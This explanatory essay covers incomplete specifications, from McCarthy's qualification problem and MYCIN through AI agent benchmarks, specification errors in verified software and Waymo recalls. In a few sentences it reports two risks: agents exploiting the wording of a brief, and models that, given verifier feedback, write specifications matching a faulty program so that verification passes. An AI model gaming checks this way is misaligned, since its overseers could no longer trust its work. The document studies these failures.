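People interpret incomplete instructions. Smith points out that a soldier can face a court martial for following an order to murder civilians, because society expects him to use judgement when an instruction doesn't fit the situation. Contracts likewise depend on readers knowing, without being told, that a refrigerator should not throw things at its owner. Smith wrote in 1985 that computer programs had no such common sense.

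## The view that general-purpose AI can handle what nobody specified

The computer scientist John McCarthy began calling for programs with common sense in 1958, and Smith later complained that programs had none. People who hold the newest of the five views think language models now have a good deal of common sense. They believe brittleness came from hand-written rules and fades as systems learn from text and experience instead.

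### The qualification problem

In an old puzzle, three missionaries and three cannibals have to cross a river in a rowing boat that holds two people. The cannibals will eat the missionaries if they ever outnumber them on either bank. McCarthy (1980), in *Missionaries and Cannibals*, imagined posing this to someone who suggests using a bridge half a mile upstream, which the puzzle neither mentions nor rules out. When the person hears the intended solution, he objects that the boat might leak or have no oars, and then that a sea monster might swallow it.

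Adding "there are oars" to the puzzle isn't enough, because the boat also needs rowlocks, and the oars have to fit them. No finite list of conditions guarantees that an action will work. McCarthy called this the *qualification problem* in *Circumscription* and proposed a way round it. A program would have a general rule that a boat can cross a river unless something prevents it, and would assume that nothing does unless the facts it has imply otherwise. If somebody adds that the boat leaks, the program withdraws its conclusion that the boat can cross.

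In ordinary logic, new facts can't undo an implication. If E and S imply R in Jackson's formula, they still imply it when more facts are added. McCarthy accepted that his program's conclusions would only be guesses. Such guesses are safe in a puzzle, which by convention leaves out nothing relevant, but on a real river bank he would have treated them as hypotheses.

Programmers still had to write down what the program should know about boats, leaks and oars. McCarthy admitted in 1984 that expressing common sense in formal terms had proved very difficult.

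### A medical program without common sense

In *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*, McCarthy (1984) uses the example of MYCIN, an *expert system*, or program meant to reproduce a specialist's knowledge. MYCIN advised doctors on treating meningitis and bacterial infections of the blood. Doctors answered its questions about symptoms and laboratory tests, and it matched the answers against its rules to recommend antibiotics. McCarthy reports that when doctors used it as intended, it scored better than practising physicians and about as well as experts in bacterial disease.

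If a user told MYCIN that a patient had cholera bacteria in his intestines, it recommended two weeks of the antibiotic tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would probably die of cholera long before that. MYCIN's rules covered bacteria, symptoms and treatments, but included nothing about illness or death.

McCarthy called such programs brittle, meaning that they were hard to extend beyond their original scope and usually didn't recognise their own limits. MYCIN could do so in one crude way. If a doctor typed in a bacterium identified only after the program was finished, such as the one behind Legionnaires' disease, it replied "unrecognized response". That was unhelpful but fairly safe, since the doctor knew to look elsewhere. MYCIN gave no such warning with its cholera advice.

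McCarthy thought a doctor would know to treat the diarrhoea anyway. In his view, MYCIN worked reasonably well as long as its users supplied the common sense.

### How a language model fills in what people leave out

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text. Suppose a story contains the sentence "They found the boat, but they couldn't row it because someone had stolen the oars." A model that can predict "oars" has picked up, without anyone listing it, one of the conditions that McCarthy's programmers would have had to write as a rule.

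Further training turns this into useful behaviour. People compare pairs of answers to the same request, and developers adjust the model to produce more of the kind people prefer. Some developers also write principles and have a model judge answers against them. After only the first stage of training, a model might continue a request for a letter by adding three more requests. After the later stages, it writes the letter and tends to avoid readings that fit the words but that nobody would want.

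Suppose Maya has an AI agent that can read her email and spend her money, and she tells it, "Order a cake for Dad's party on Saturday." She hasn't mentioned that:

- the cake should arrive before the party, at the place where the party is
- it should feed everyone who is coming
- it should cost roughly what people pay for a cake
- her cousin is allergic to nuts
- the party is a surprise

An ordinary ordering program would need a field for each of these. The agent can get the timing and price from its general knowledge of parties. It can find the address and number of guests in the invitation, and it can learn about the allergy if the cousin mentioned it in an email. But if nobody wrote that the party is a surprise, the agent might have the bakery send its confirmation to an address that Dad also reads. Training on more text won't fix that, because only Maya knows the missing fact.

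Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) argue for general-purpose AI in *Remote Labor Index* by comparing it with calculators. Calculators replaced people who did sums for a living, but couldn't do the other jobs those people went on to learn. An AI with general skills could learn those jobs too. If that is right, nobody has to foresee each task and write rules for it. Woods has heard similar promises since 1987, but this paper supports its promise with measurements.

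### Real freelance projects

Mazeika and colleagues wanted to know how much paid remote work AI agents could do from start to finish. They bought samples of past work from 358 freelancers on Upwork, a website where clients hire people for remote projects. They also collected some projects elsewhere. After several rounds of checking, they kept 240 projects in fields such as architecture, game development, product design and data analysis. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, though some took more than 100 hours.

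Each project consists of a written brief, the files needed for the work, and what the professional delivered. The agent gets the brief and the files. Three people then compare its work with the professional's, and each decides whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. The majority decides, and the score is:

automation rate = projects with acceptable AI work ÷ projects attempted

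The researchers had first tried a detailed checklist for each project, but found that work could satisfy the checklist and still fall short of professional standards, especially in design. The checklists were incomplete specifications, so the judges had to supply what they left out. The index is therefore a fairly good test of the view, because an agent can't pass by meeting only the written demands.

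In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, scored 2.5%, and the other five scored between 0.8% and 2.1%. Many of the failures had little to do with unstated wishes. For example, agents delivered eight seconds of video when the client wanted eight minutes, or drew a house inconsistently from one view to the next. About 18% of their deliverables had corrupt or unusable files.

Thirteen months later, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported scores of 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both the company's Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The number of projects the best agent completed thus rose from about six to nearly a hundred. Such a large improvement across so many kinds of work is strong evidence for the view, since nobody wrote separate rules for logos and floor plans. However, the best agent still failed on almost three in five projects.

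The 94% agreement rate between judges in the original study is weak evidence that people agree on which AI work is good enough, because the judges rejected almost everything. Two judges who each accepted a random 3% of projects, without looking at them, would also agree 94% of the time. This weakness matters more now that much of the work is close to acceptable. Mazeika and colleagues expected agreement to fall as the agents' work became more complex.

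### How long a task AI can complete

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures the difficulty of a task by the time it takes a skilled person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals to do each task, usually with the same instructions as the AI, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the AI on the same tasks and fits a curve to the results. Such a curve can be written as:

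p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the AI's chance of success, t is the time a person needs, and β determines how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. The *time horizon*, h, is the task length at which the model should succeed half the time, since the fraction is 1/2 when t equals h. The horizon measures how long a person works, not how long the AI does, which is usually much less.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the best public models have a time horizon of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. They estimate that it now doubles every 3.6 months.

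An agent that succeeds half the time overall may still succeed every time on some tasks and fail every time on others. METR looked at how a version of GPT-5 with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes did on tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours. The agent always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and varied on the rest. Running it again would therefore help with some tasks but not others.

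The growth rate is better established than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%, whereas a systematic error in those times could make the horizons 2.3 times longer or shorter. The human times are least certain for long tasks. For the version of its test released in January, METR (2026) had measured them for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. Doublings also don't all represent the same amount of progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks.

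A more serious problem for the view is that METR's main tasks are well specified, with clear success criteria that a computer can check. Open-ended work lacks such criteria. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their performance drops substantially when people judge the whole result instead of relying on an automatic test. Mazeika and colleagues found something similar with their checklists.

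The November update therefore included tasks that need judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR had models design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This may be partly because of how developers train them. Much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics comes from letting a model try many times and rewarding the attempts that an automatic check accepts, which is harder when nobody can define success precisely. But models are improving here too. METR rated their test designs "clearly below the bar" a year earlier and those of newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar".

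Real offices are messier still. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared data on work inside OpenAI and Google with the METR horizons expected from the same models' scores on other benchmarks. At 80% reliability, the expected horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. The expected horizons were extrapolations, not METR's own measurements, and the companies' tasks differ from METR's in many ways. Still, METR would expect a gap. It compares its test conditions to those of a new employee, who missed earlier conversations and doesn't know what colleagues take for granted. Much of what nobody specifies at work is this sort of background knowledge.

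### Average success and rare cases

Critics can accept these gains and still object that average performance is a poor guide to rare cases. A failure rate of one in twenty is tolerable for logos, because a designer can reject the bad ones, but nobody would accept it in a flight computer. METR's curve illustrates the gap between these standards. If β is 1 and the horizon is 27 hours, the model would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a person 6 hours 45 minutes, but 99% of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes.

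This is only an illustration, because METR doesn't publish a horizon for 99% success. Measuring one would take many more short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. The Remote Labor Index also has too few projects to measure very high reliability. If an agent completed all 230 projects that the index's makers keep secret for testing, it could still fail on as many as 1.3% of similar projects (at 95% confidence). By comparison, the newest airliners have a fatal accident about once in 25 million flights.

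One reply is that reliability is also improving. METR expects horizons at higher reliability to follow a similar trend. If the curve in the illustration kept its shape and the horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months, the 99% horizon would grow from 16 minutes to 27 hours in about two years.

Another argument is that general knowledge should help most in rare cases. The designers of the Thule radar did not think of the moon, so their system could not take it into account. A language model has read about the moon many times, and might well mention it if someone asked what else could reflect a radar signal.

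That is a good reply, but knowing a fact is not the same as thinking of it at the right moment. McCarthy pointed out that people normally picture a river with no bridge or sea monster before considering any other possibility. Common sense saves them from listing endless conditions by letting them assume that the situation is normal, but in rare cases that assumption is wrong, and people make mistakes too. General-purpose AI should therefore be much less brittle than MYCIN in everyday situations, but its performance in unusual ones has to be measured separately.

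### A brief and a judge

The Remote Labor Index also leaves out part of the problem, because people had already filled many of the gaps that a real client would leave in a brief. The freelancers who supplied the briefs had done the work themselves, so the briefs contained enough information to finish it. The researchers asked the freelancers for anything that was missing, and excluded projects that required talking to the client or working in a team.

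At the end of each project, judges also compare the result with a professional's work, spending 11 minutes on average. Most jobs have no professional's version to compare against. A quick comparison may also miss a flaw that appears only in use, or fail to reveal that an agent has exploited the wording of the brief.

Supporters can answer that plenty of real work comes with a brief, and that clients inspect what they pay for. For a logo or a floor plan, the index closely resembles real work. It is weaker evidence about a system that runs a hospital ward's drug orders overnight, because nobody writes a new brief for each patient and a mistake may do harm before anyone inspects the result.

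### Guessing or asking

An agent that fills in what people leave out will sometimes get it wrong. The result may look as finished as a correct one, so the user gets no warning, just as MYCIN's users got none about cholera. The obvious remedy is for the agent to ask. McCarthy noted that a program that has based a plan on an assumption can either carry it out at once or look for more facts first.

Asking about everything would defeat the purpose, since the user would have to write the full specification after all. If the answer would settle the matter, a question is worth asking when:

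chance that the guess is wrong × cost of a wrong guess > cost of asking

Suppose Maya values the time it takes her to answer a question at 50p. If there is a 5% chance that the party is a surprise, and ruining it would be as bad for her as losing £100, the expected loss from guessing is £5, so the agent should ask. If there is a 30% chance that she would have preferred a different colour of icing, but she would mind only as much as losing £1, the expected loss is 30p, so the agent should choose without asking.

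The rule works only if the agent's estimates are accurate. If the agent wrongly puts the chance of a surprise party at 0.1%, the expected cost of guessing seems to be only 10p, and it orders the cake without asking. An overconfident agent asks too little in the cases where it is most likely to be mistaken.

An agent that never asks questions could still earn the high scores above, because METR's main tasks are self-contained and the index excludes conversation with the client. Fakhoury and colleagues' experiment shows that questions can help, since programmers judged code correctly far more often after answering two of them. But TiCoder's designers built it to ask questions, so the experiment doesn't show that a general-purpose agent would notice a gap in its instructions by itself.

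A direct test of whether agents notice a missing detail would give them the same job with and without one crucial detail, and count how often they ask for it in each case. The test needs the complete version because an agent that asks every time has not noticed that the detail is missing.

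## How often the specification is the part that is wrong

The value of proving that a program meets its specification depends on how many failures come from errors in the program and how many come from a specification that describes the wrong behavior.

### Leveson's claim

Nancy Leveson, who has studied software in dangerous systems for some forty years, gives the most extreme answer. She wrote in 2020 that none of the hundreds of software-related accidents she had seen involved "erroneous implementation of correct, complete, and safe requirements", and that formal verification would have prevented none of them. Tony Hoare, one of the founders of formal methods, had similarly admitted in 1996 that failures had nearly always come from poor analysis of requirements or poor management, and that the world did not suffer much from the problem his research was meant to solve.

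The word "complete" in Leveson's claim lets people redescribe almost any coding fault as a missing requirement, because some extra safeguard could have prevented almost any accident. Suppose a typing error in a lift's code makes the doors open between floors, although the requirements forbid this, and someone falls. The requirements could also have demanded a mechanical lock that holds the doors shut between floors, which would have prevented the fall. The requirements were therefore incomplete, and the accident doesn't count against the claim. Leveson seems to redescribe faults this way herself. She wrote that when others blame a program's logic, she always finds that the flaw came from inadequate requirements.

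If no accident could refute the claim, it can't show how much proofs would help. To make the claim testable, one could check whether the specification, as it stood before the accident, forbade what the machine did.

### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a Canadian radiotherapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. It could treat patients with either a weak electron beam or X-rays, which it made by firing an electron beam about a hundred times stronger at a metal target. If the strong beam came on when the target was not in place, it hit the patient directly.

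At least two faults in the program let this happen. If an operator selected X-rays by mistake and corrected the entry within about eight seconds, the machine could end up half changed, with the target moved aside and the beam still at X-ray strength. The other fault was in the check of the machine's position, which the program ran only when a stored number was not zero. The program added 1 to this number on each pass while it prepared a treatment, but the number went back to zero after 255, so the program skipped the check on every 256th pass. Storing a 1 each time, instead of adding 1, would have removed the fault.

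Prokop, in *Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance*, counts four deaths among the six patients and, like Jackson, classes the case as a programming error. Leveson could respond by pointing to the machine's history. Her *Medical Devices* explains that two earlier machines, the Therac-6 and the Therac-20, had hardware safety locks and gave software only a limited role, while the Therac-25 relied on software for much of that protection. An independent lock would have kept the strong beam off no matter what the program did. The makers had also written down little about what the software should do, so it is hard to say that the program broke its specification.

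The program had faults and its requirements had gaps, and correcting either would probably have saved the patients. This weakens Leveson's conclusion about proofs. If engineers had specified that the strong beam comes on only with the target in place, and then tried to prove that the program met this requirement, the attempt should have exposed both faults. Someone would first have had to write the requirement, but it is not difficult to think of.

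Experts can classify the same accident differently even when they agree on the facts. The first Ariane 5 rocket was destroyed in 1996 after its guidance software tried to convert a number that was too large for the space reserved for it. Prokop calls this a programming error. Leveson points out that the same software had been safe in the Ariane 4, so she thinks the mistake was reusing it in a different rocket.

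### Counts of accidents and errors

In 1995 Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), published an analysis of 34 incidents involving control systems, which HSE's *Out of control* (2003) repeats unchanged. FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe* gives the primary causes:

| Primary cause | Share of incidents |
|---|---|
| Inadequate specification | 44% |
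| Changes after the system entered service | 20% |
| Design and implementation | 15% |
| Operation and maintenance | 15% |
| Installation and commissioning | 6% |

The 44% represents about 15 incidents, so the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 29% to 61%. The comparison with design and implementation, which accounts for about five incidents, is a little more certain. Of the roughly 20 incidents attributed to one or the other, specification accounts for about 15, or 75%, with an interval of 53% to 89%.

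These intervals account for chance but not for how HSE chose its cases. HSE wrote the booklet to show that people could have prevented obvious defects, and a missing requirement illustrates that well. HSE also named a single primary cause for each incident, as NHTSA did for car crashes. For the Warsaw landing, an analyst could have named either the crew's decisions, as the investigators did, or the rule that kept the reversers locked.

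Lutz (1993), in *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems*, studied software errors with potentially significant or catastrophic effects, 87 on the Voyager spacecraft and 122 on Galileo. Engineers found them while testing the assembled software. The errors arose most often because the written requirements differed from what the spacecraft needed, or because people misunderstood how the software connected to the rest of the system. Programmers normally test the separate parts before this stage, which removes many coding faults but few misunderstandings about what the parts are for.

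Prokop's count covers 55 incidents between 1962 and 2023, nine in ten of them in aerospace. Two NASA teams collected every well-documented case they could find of software that behaved unexpectedly and that people might have written differently with hindsight. Prokop judged that extra code would have averted 40% of the incidents, and she treats missing code as much the same as a missing requirement. She attributed only 16% to programming errors. At least 44% involved neither missing code nor programming errors, and some of those came from wrong data or commands, such as the confusion between metric and imperial units that destroyed the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999.

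Missing code is much easier to identify after an accident than before. In 2007, F-22 fighter jets had a software problem when crossing the international date line on their first deployment. Extra code would have prevented it, but Prokop asks whether anyone should have written a requirement about crossing the date line. She suggests a realistic test might have been a better way to find the problem.

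The sociologist Donald MacKenzie counted deaths instead of incidents. In 1994 he estimated, mostly from published reports, that computer-related accidents had killed about 1,100 people by the end of 1992. He attributed more than 90% of the deaths to the way people and computers interacted, and about 3% to software errors. A few disasters can dominate such a count. In 1991 a Patriot missile battery failed to stop an incoming missile because a rounding error had grown over time, and 28 soldiers died. That one programming error accounts for 2.5% of the total, which is most of the share attributed to software errors. It is also hard to tell from MacKenzie's largest category how often the specification was wrong, because a display that confuses a pilot may match its specification exactly.

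Other evidence suggests that many software faults come from later changes. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) cites a US Food and Drug Administration study of 3,140 medical device recalls between 1992 and 1998. Faulty software caused 242 of them, and in 192 of those, programmers had introduced the defect while changing the software. A change can break working code or carry out a mistaken request, so this figure doesn't show whether the program or the specification was wrong. In either case, a proof about the original version would not have covered the change.

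Accident counts also omit the faults that testing removed. Testing usually compares a program with its specification, so it catches coding faults better than specification faults. Suppose a new system has 100 coding faults and 20 specification faults, and testing removes 98% of the coding faults and half of the specification faults, leaving two coding faults and ten specification faults. Most accidents will then start with the specification, even though the system began with five times as many coding faults. A proof that the program meets its specification could prevent at most two of the remaining twelve faults, although it might also replace some of the testing.

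### Bugs in verified systems

If a formally verified system's proof is valid, any remaining bug must come from the specification, the assumptions, the tools or unverified code.

Fonseca and colleagues (2017) found 16 bugs in three verified *distributed systems*, in which several computers work together over a network. Goldweber, Yu and colleagues report in *IronSpec* that only two of the bugs were in specifications. The other 14 were in the verification tools or the "shim layers", ordinary code that connects the verified program to the rest of the computer. The main danger in this study was that the proofs covered too little.

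Goldweber and colleagues looked only for mistakes in specifications. Their tool flags specifications that barely restrict a program's output. It also makes small changes to a specification and reruns the existing proof. If the proof still passes with a stricter version, the original permitted something the program never does, and a person has to decide whether that was intended. The researchers also wrote short proofs about particular cases. One showed that a sorting specification would accept 1, 42, 100 as the sorted form of 1, 6, 7, 2.

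Developers of six verified systems confirmed ten mistakes in their specifications. The specification for Amazon's encryption library would have accepted a program that turned every message into a single zero byte. The library's actual code appeared to be correct, but the gap could have hidden a future bug.

Three of the ten mistakes concerned what an attacker could do, which is an assumption about the environment. Two of these were in QBFT, a method that computers in a blockchain use to agree on its contents. Its developers had wrongly assumed that attackers could not pass on certain signatures they had received. They had also wrongly allowed attackers to use honest participants' signatures without having received them. The two mistakes partly cancelled out, and when Goldweber and colleagues corrected only the first, the proof of the whole system failed.

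Ji (2024), in *Finding False Assurance in Formal Verification of Software Systems*, changed programs but not their specifications and checked whether the altered programs still passed verification. This helped confirm 13 gaps in the specification of one verified system and 21 in another.

| Systems | Specification | Assumptions about the environment | Tools or unverified code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three distributed systems (Fonseca and colleagues) | 2 | Not listed separately | 14 |
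| Six verified systems (Goldweber and colleagues) | 7 | 3 | Not studied |
| Two verified systems (Ji) | 34 | Not studied | Not studied |

Adding up the columns would be misleading, because two of the three teams set out to find mistakes in specifications. Their results show that such mistakes are common even in the work of specialists, but not that they outnumber bugs elsewhere. Most were harmless while the existing program stayed in place. In a more serious case, in January 2022, the lending platform Notional Finance found that a verified program already in use had a flaw that let someone spend the same money twice. Part of the specification was *vacuous*, meaning that it was true no matter what the program did.

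A milder example from October 2025 concerns leftpad, a small program that adds characters to the front of a text until it reaches a chosen width. Many people have published versions with proofs that they are correct. Computer Things' *Three ways formally verified code can go wrong in practice* (2025) discusses an article arguing that most of these versions have bugs. A computer may store "é" as two characters, an "e" and an accent. To pad this to a width of five, the program counts two characters and adds three dashes, so the result is only four spaces wide on the screen. The proofs concern the number of characters, which is a proxy for the width people see.

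Computer Things classes this as a proof of the wrong property, but warns that the boundaries are fuzzy. A well-known bug in a search program arose because people forgot, as in the factorial example, that a computer's numbers can have a maximum size. This could be called either a wrong property or a false assumption. The proof offers no protection in either case, but the remedy differs, since developers could restate the property in the first case or allow larger numbers in the second.

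### Can AI check a specification?

People increasingly ask language models to write both programs and specifications, so a wrong specification may get less human attention than before. In October 2026, Amster and colleagues published a collection of 3,234 pairs, each containing a request in English and a formal specification that may or may not match it. The Dafny part includes 182 deliberately faulty examples. The verifier accepts the program in every one, but the people who made the examples required this, so they can't be used to estimate how often such failures occur.

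A simple way to look for such mistakes is to show a language model the request and the specification and ask whether they match. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored between 79.6 and 84.0, depending on the formal language. The score is the average of the percentage of faithful specifications the model accepts and the percentage of faulty ones it rejects, so a model that accepted everything would score 50.

A third of the pairs contain harmless rewrites, such as an added double negative. Without them, a judge could score well by noticing edits to the specification rather than understanding it.

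Amster and colleagues think that reading the request biases a model's judgment of the specification, because a model that has just read "remove the first item" tends to interpret the specification as describing that. Their tool, claimcheck, therefore uses two models. One translates the specification into plain English without seeing the request, and the other compares this translation with the request without seeing the specification. In one case, the request was to remove the first item of a list, but the translation described a result containing everything except the *last* item, so the second model rejected the specification.

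This raised the scores by 8.2 to 9.8 points, to between 87.9 and 93.1. Part of the gain came from also giving the judge a list of harmless rewrites and typical mistakes. When the single judge had the same list, claimcheck's advantage shrank to 4.2 to 6.0 points. Another experiment supports the explanation about bias. When the translator could see the request, the share of faulty specifications that the tool caught fell by 6.0 to 8.8 points.

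Most of the improvement came from fewer false alarms, and avoiding those is less important for safety than catching faults. In the formal language Lean, claimcheck caught 88.4% of the faulty specifications, while the single judge with the list caught 95.9%. The advantage also depends on the model. Gemini 3.7 Flash already scored between 91.4 and 94.8 with a single question, and a version of claimcheck added little.

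On the Dafny examples, claimcheck caught 94.5% of faulty specifications and accepted 91.7% of faithful ones. At those rates, if 100 of a company's 1,000 specifications were faulty, it would flag about 95 of them and miss about five. It would also flag about 75 that were fine, leaving people about 170 to check. The real share of faulty specifications may be higher than 10%. Amster and colleagues cite a 2025 collection of programming tasks whose makers read their own specifications and found about a tenth too weak and another sixth poorly translated.

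The test also used short specifications with artificial faults, many of them crude. In two of the four languages, most of the faulty examples stated the opposite of the request.

### Do stronger models write better specifications?

In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied the mistakes that models make on their own. They collected 1,403 C programs people had written for programming contests, 903 of which gave wrong answers. Three models received the contest problem and a program, without being told whether the program was correct, and wrote a specification for checking the program. A faithful specification should make a wrong program fail verification.

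These are the results for the 903 wrong programs:

| Model | Specifications in valid notation | Specifications judged faithful | Wrong programs that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 54% | 24.6% | 83 |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 57% | 24.3% | 69 |
| GPT-5.5 | 81% | 26.0% | 33 |

GPT-5.5 was much better at writing specifications the verifier could read, but hardly better at specifying what the contest problem required. It let fewer wrong programs through, 33 in all. Wang and colleagues classed 27 of those 33 specifications as "misled", meaning that they described what the faulty program did instead of what the problem required. The other six were too weak to expose the bug.

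Wang and colleagues gave the models the verifier's error messages and let them revise their specifications. This helped all three models when the program was correct. For wrong programs, it helped the two weaker models, but the number of faithful specifications from GPT-5.5 fell slightly, from 256 to 251. The researchers suspect that the feedback can push a model towards describing the faulty program, since that is one way to make the verification pass.

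The automatic classifier could not classify 303 of GPT-5.5's specifications, often because they were complicated, so the comparison may understate the model's advantage. If all 303 were faithful, its share of faithful specifications would be 60% instead of 26%. However, when people read 50 specifications from each model, they judged 15 of GPT-5.5's faithful, against 14 and 12 for the others, which doesn't suggest that the advantage was greatly understated. The researchers also switched off the models' extended reasoning, and GPT-5.5 was no longer OpenAI's newest model.

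Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, reached a more favourable conclusion about models' grasp of intent. They asked six models to specify 164 short programming tasks in the formal language Rocq. The best, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, succeeded on only 28%, but the main problem was invalid notation, not misunderstanding of the task. To count as a success, a specification also needed computer-checked proofs, found by a language model, that it accepted every correct example. Specifications written by human experts passed on only 30% of the tasks when the same model searched for proofs, so the low score reflects the difficulty of the proofs more than the quality of the specifications.

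Tests of specifications can have the opposite weakness and pass a specification that is useless. In *Beyond Type-checking*, Nair, Liu and colleagues (2026) deliberately built a specification that scored perfectly on soundness and completeness in their tests, although its precondition ruled out every input the program was supposed to handle. Similarly, if a bank's specification applied only to withdrawals that were both above and below zero, any program would meet it, because no such withdrawal exists. Nair and colleagues did not measure how often models write specifications like this.

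### What would settle the question

A better count would start from the harm instead of the suspected cause. Researchers could list every death or serious injury over several years that involved a computer-controlled machine, whether or not anyone blamed the software, and draw a random sample. Two people would then examine each case separately, using the documents that existed before the accident, and answer the same questions:

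- Did a written specification forbid what the machine did?
- Did the specification rely on something false about the world?
- Did the fault lie in hardware, data or code that the specification did not cover?
- Would correcting the program alone have prevented the harm?
- Would correcting the specification alone have prevented it?

More than one answer could be yes, as with the Therac-25, so nobody would have to choose a single primary cause. The researchers would also report how often the two people agreed. HSE's *Learning from incidents involving E/E/PE systems* is part of a project to create a scheme for learning from failures of electrical and electronic systems, which could be a starting point. With about 380 accidents, the researchers could estimate a share near 44% to within five percentage points.

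The testable form of Leveson's claim would be false if written specifications had often forbidden what the machines did and correcting the programs would have prevented the harm. If such cases almost never occurred, proving that programs meet their specifications could have prevented few of these accidents, and the effort would be better spent on the specifications.

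## What happens when conditions fall outside those the designers expected

A specification covers the conditions its writers thought of, and a system that works in the open world will eventually meet others. It may then perform gradually worse, stop safely, or carry on as though nothing had changed. The first two usually leave people some time to help.

### Brittleness and the people who cover for it

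David Woods expects automated systems to collapse suddenly at their limits unless they can stretch, an ability he calls graceful extensibility. He says the people responsible for these systems don't realise how brittle the designs are, because staff adapt and fill the gaps, so the systems fail less often than one would expect.

Suppose a supermarket's software orders bread based on past sales. Before the town's summer fair, the manager always doubles the order by hand. The shop hardly ever runs out, so head office concludes that the software works and takes away the manager's override. At the next fair, the bread sells out by ten in the morning. The software was just as brittle in earlier years, but head office couldn't tell from the sales figures.

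The blog Surfing Complexity describes the same pattern among engineers who run large computer services. When a problem arises that nobody planned for, the engineers improvise, for example by redirecting traffic or adding machines by hand. People then tend to say the system couldn't handle the problem, but they would say it could if they counted the engineers as part of the system. Amazon's staff improvised during the DynamoDB outage, when they had no procedure for the jam of reconnecting servers.

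Woods (2015) thinks promises of better technology have distracted people from this problem for decades. *Releasing the Adaptive Power of Human Systems* dates the slogan "A little more technology will be enough, this time" to 1984 and sets it beside a timeline that runs through expert systems, cockpit automation and machine learning. Woods calls automated machines literal-minded because they can't detect whether their model matches the world they are in. For example, the radar at Thule responded to the moon as if it were a missile attack.

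This history is a reason to doubt the next such promise, but it can't show that the promise is false. The theory is also hard to test, because one can credit the people around a system when it copes with a surprise and call the system brittle when it doesn't. Robotaxis are a better test than most systems because nobody sits at the wheel, although remote staff still advise the cars and decide where they may drive.

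### Failing gently or failing obviously

Bainbridge wanted machines to fail obviously, because people can miss a slow decline. Gradual decline still seems safer than sudden collapse, and comparisons of people and machines in her day listed graceful degradation, the tendency to get worse bit by bit, as a human strength.

An automatic heater might keep a greenhouse at 20 degrees using 40% of its power on a typical night. As the door seal deteriorates over the winter, the heater needs 60%, then 80%, then 100%. The thermometer reads 20 degrees throughout. When a hard frost comes, the heater can't produce any more heat, and the seedlings die before morning.

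To a gardener who watched the thermometer, the heater failed without warning. A gardener who watched its power would have had weeks to replace the seal. What ran out was the margin:

margin = what the system can do − what conditions demand

A system's performance can look perfect until it has no spare capacity left. The heater should therefore keep holding the temperature for as long as it can, as Woods would want, and also raise an alarm at 80% power, as Bainbridge would want. Graceful extensibility differs from the silent decline she warned about because a system often extends its capacity by calling in extra people, who then know that something is wrong.

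The margin is harder to measure for a self-driving car. Its software has to classify a lane as open or closed, so a slightly different arrangement of cones can change its behaviour from correct to dangerous without a gradual decline. The software can calculate a confidence score, but this helps only if the score is lower in the cases it gets wrong.

### Waymo's recalls

American manufacturers must report safety defects to the road safety regulator, NHTSA, which publishes the filings. Waymo owns its cars, and it carries out a recall by either changing their software or restricting where they drive. Robotaxi recalls don't usually require taking the cars to a garage.

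The counts below for school buses and construction zones come from two of the company's filings with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) and *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). The flood figure comes from Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue*, and the November figure comes from Rivers (2026), *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

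| Recall | Cars | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Setting off too early at school buses (December 2025) | 3,067 | New software on every car by 17 November 2025 |
| Flooded roads (May 2026) | 3,791 | Tighter weather limits and new maps by 20 April, with a full remedy still in development in May |
| Freeway construction zones (June 2026) | 3,871 | New software on every car by 29 June |
| Closed freeway lanes (November 2026) | 4,488 | No freeway driving until Waymo finds a remedy |
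| Police hand signals (November 2026) | 4,488 | New software by 6 November |

These numbers count every car that ran the software, whether or not it misbehaved, so the two filings put the share of cars with the defect at 100%. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* cites a report that also gave 3,871 for the November recalls. That is the June figure, which covered only the fifth generation of Waymo's driving system. The November recalls also cover the sixth, so the higher number is more likely to be right.

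### School buses

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus while its red lights flash or its stop arm is out. From September 2025, some of Waymo's cars stopped or slowed for a school bus and then drove on too early. The software had a feature to keep the cars from holding up buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August changed how the software predicted what other road users would do, and afterwards the software sometimes calculated that the car was blocking the bus and should move.

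Stopped school buses are common and well within the conditions the cars were designed to handle. The problem arose because two sensible aims, waiting for the bus and keeping out of its way, came into conflict, which happened only after a change to another part of the program.

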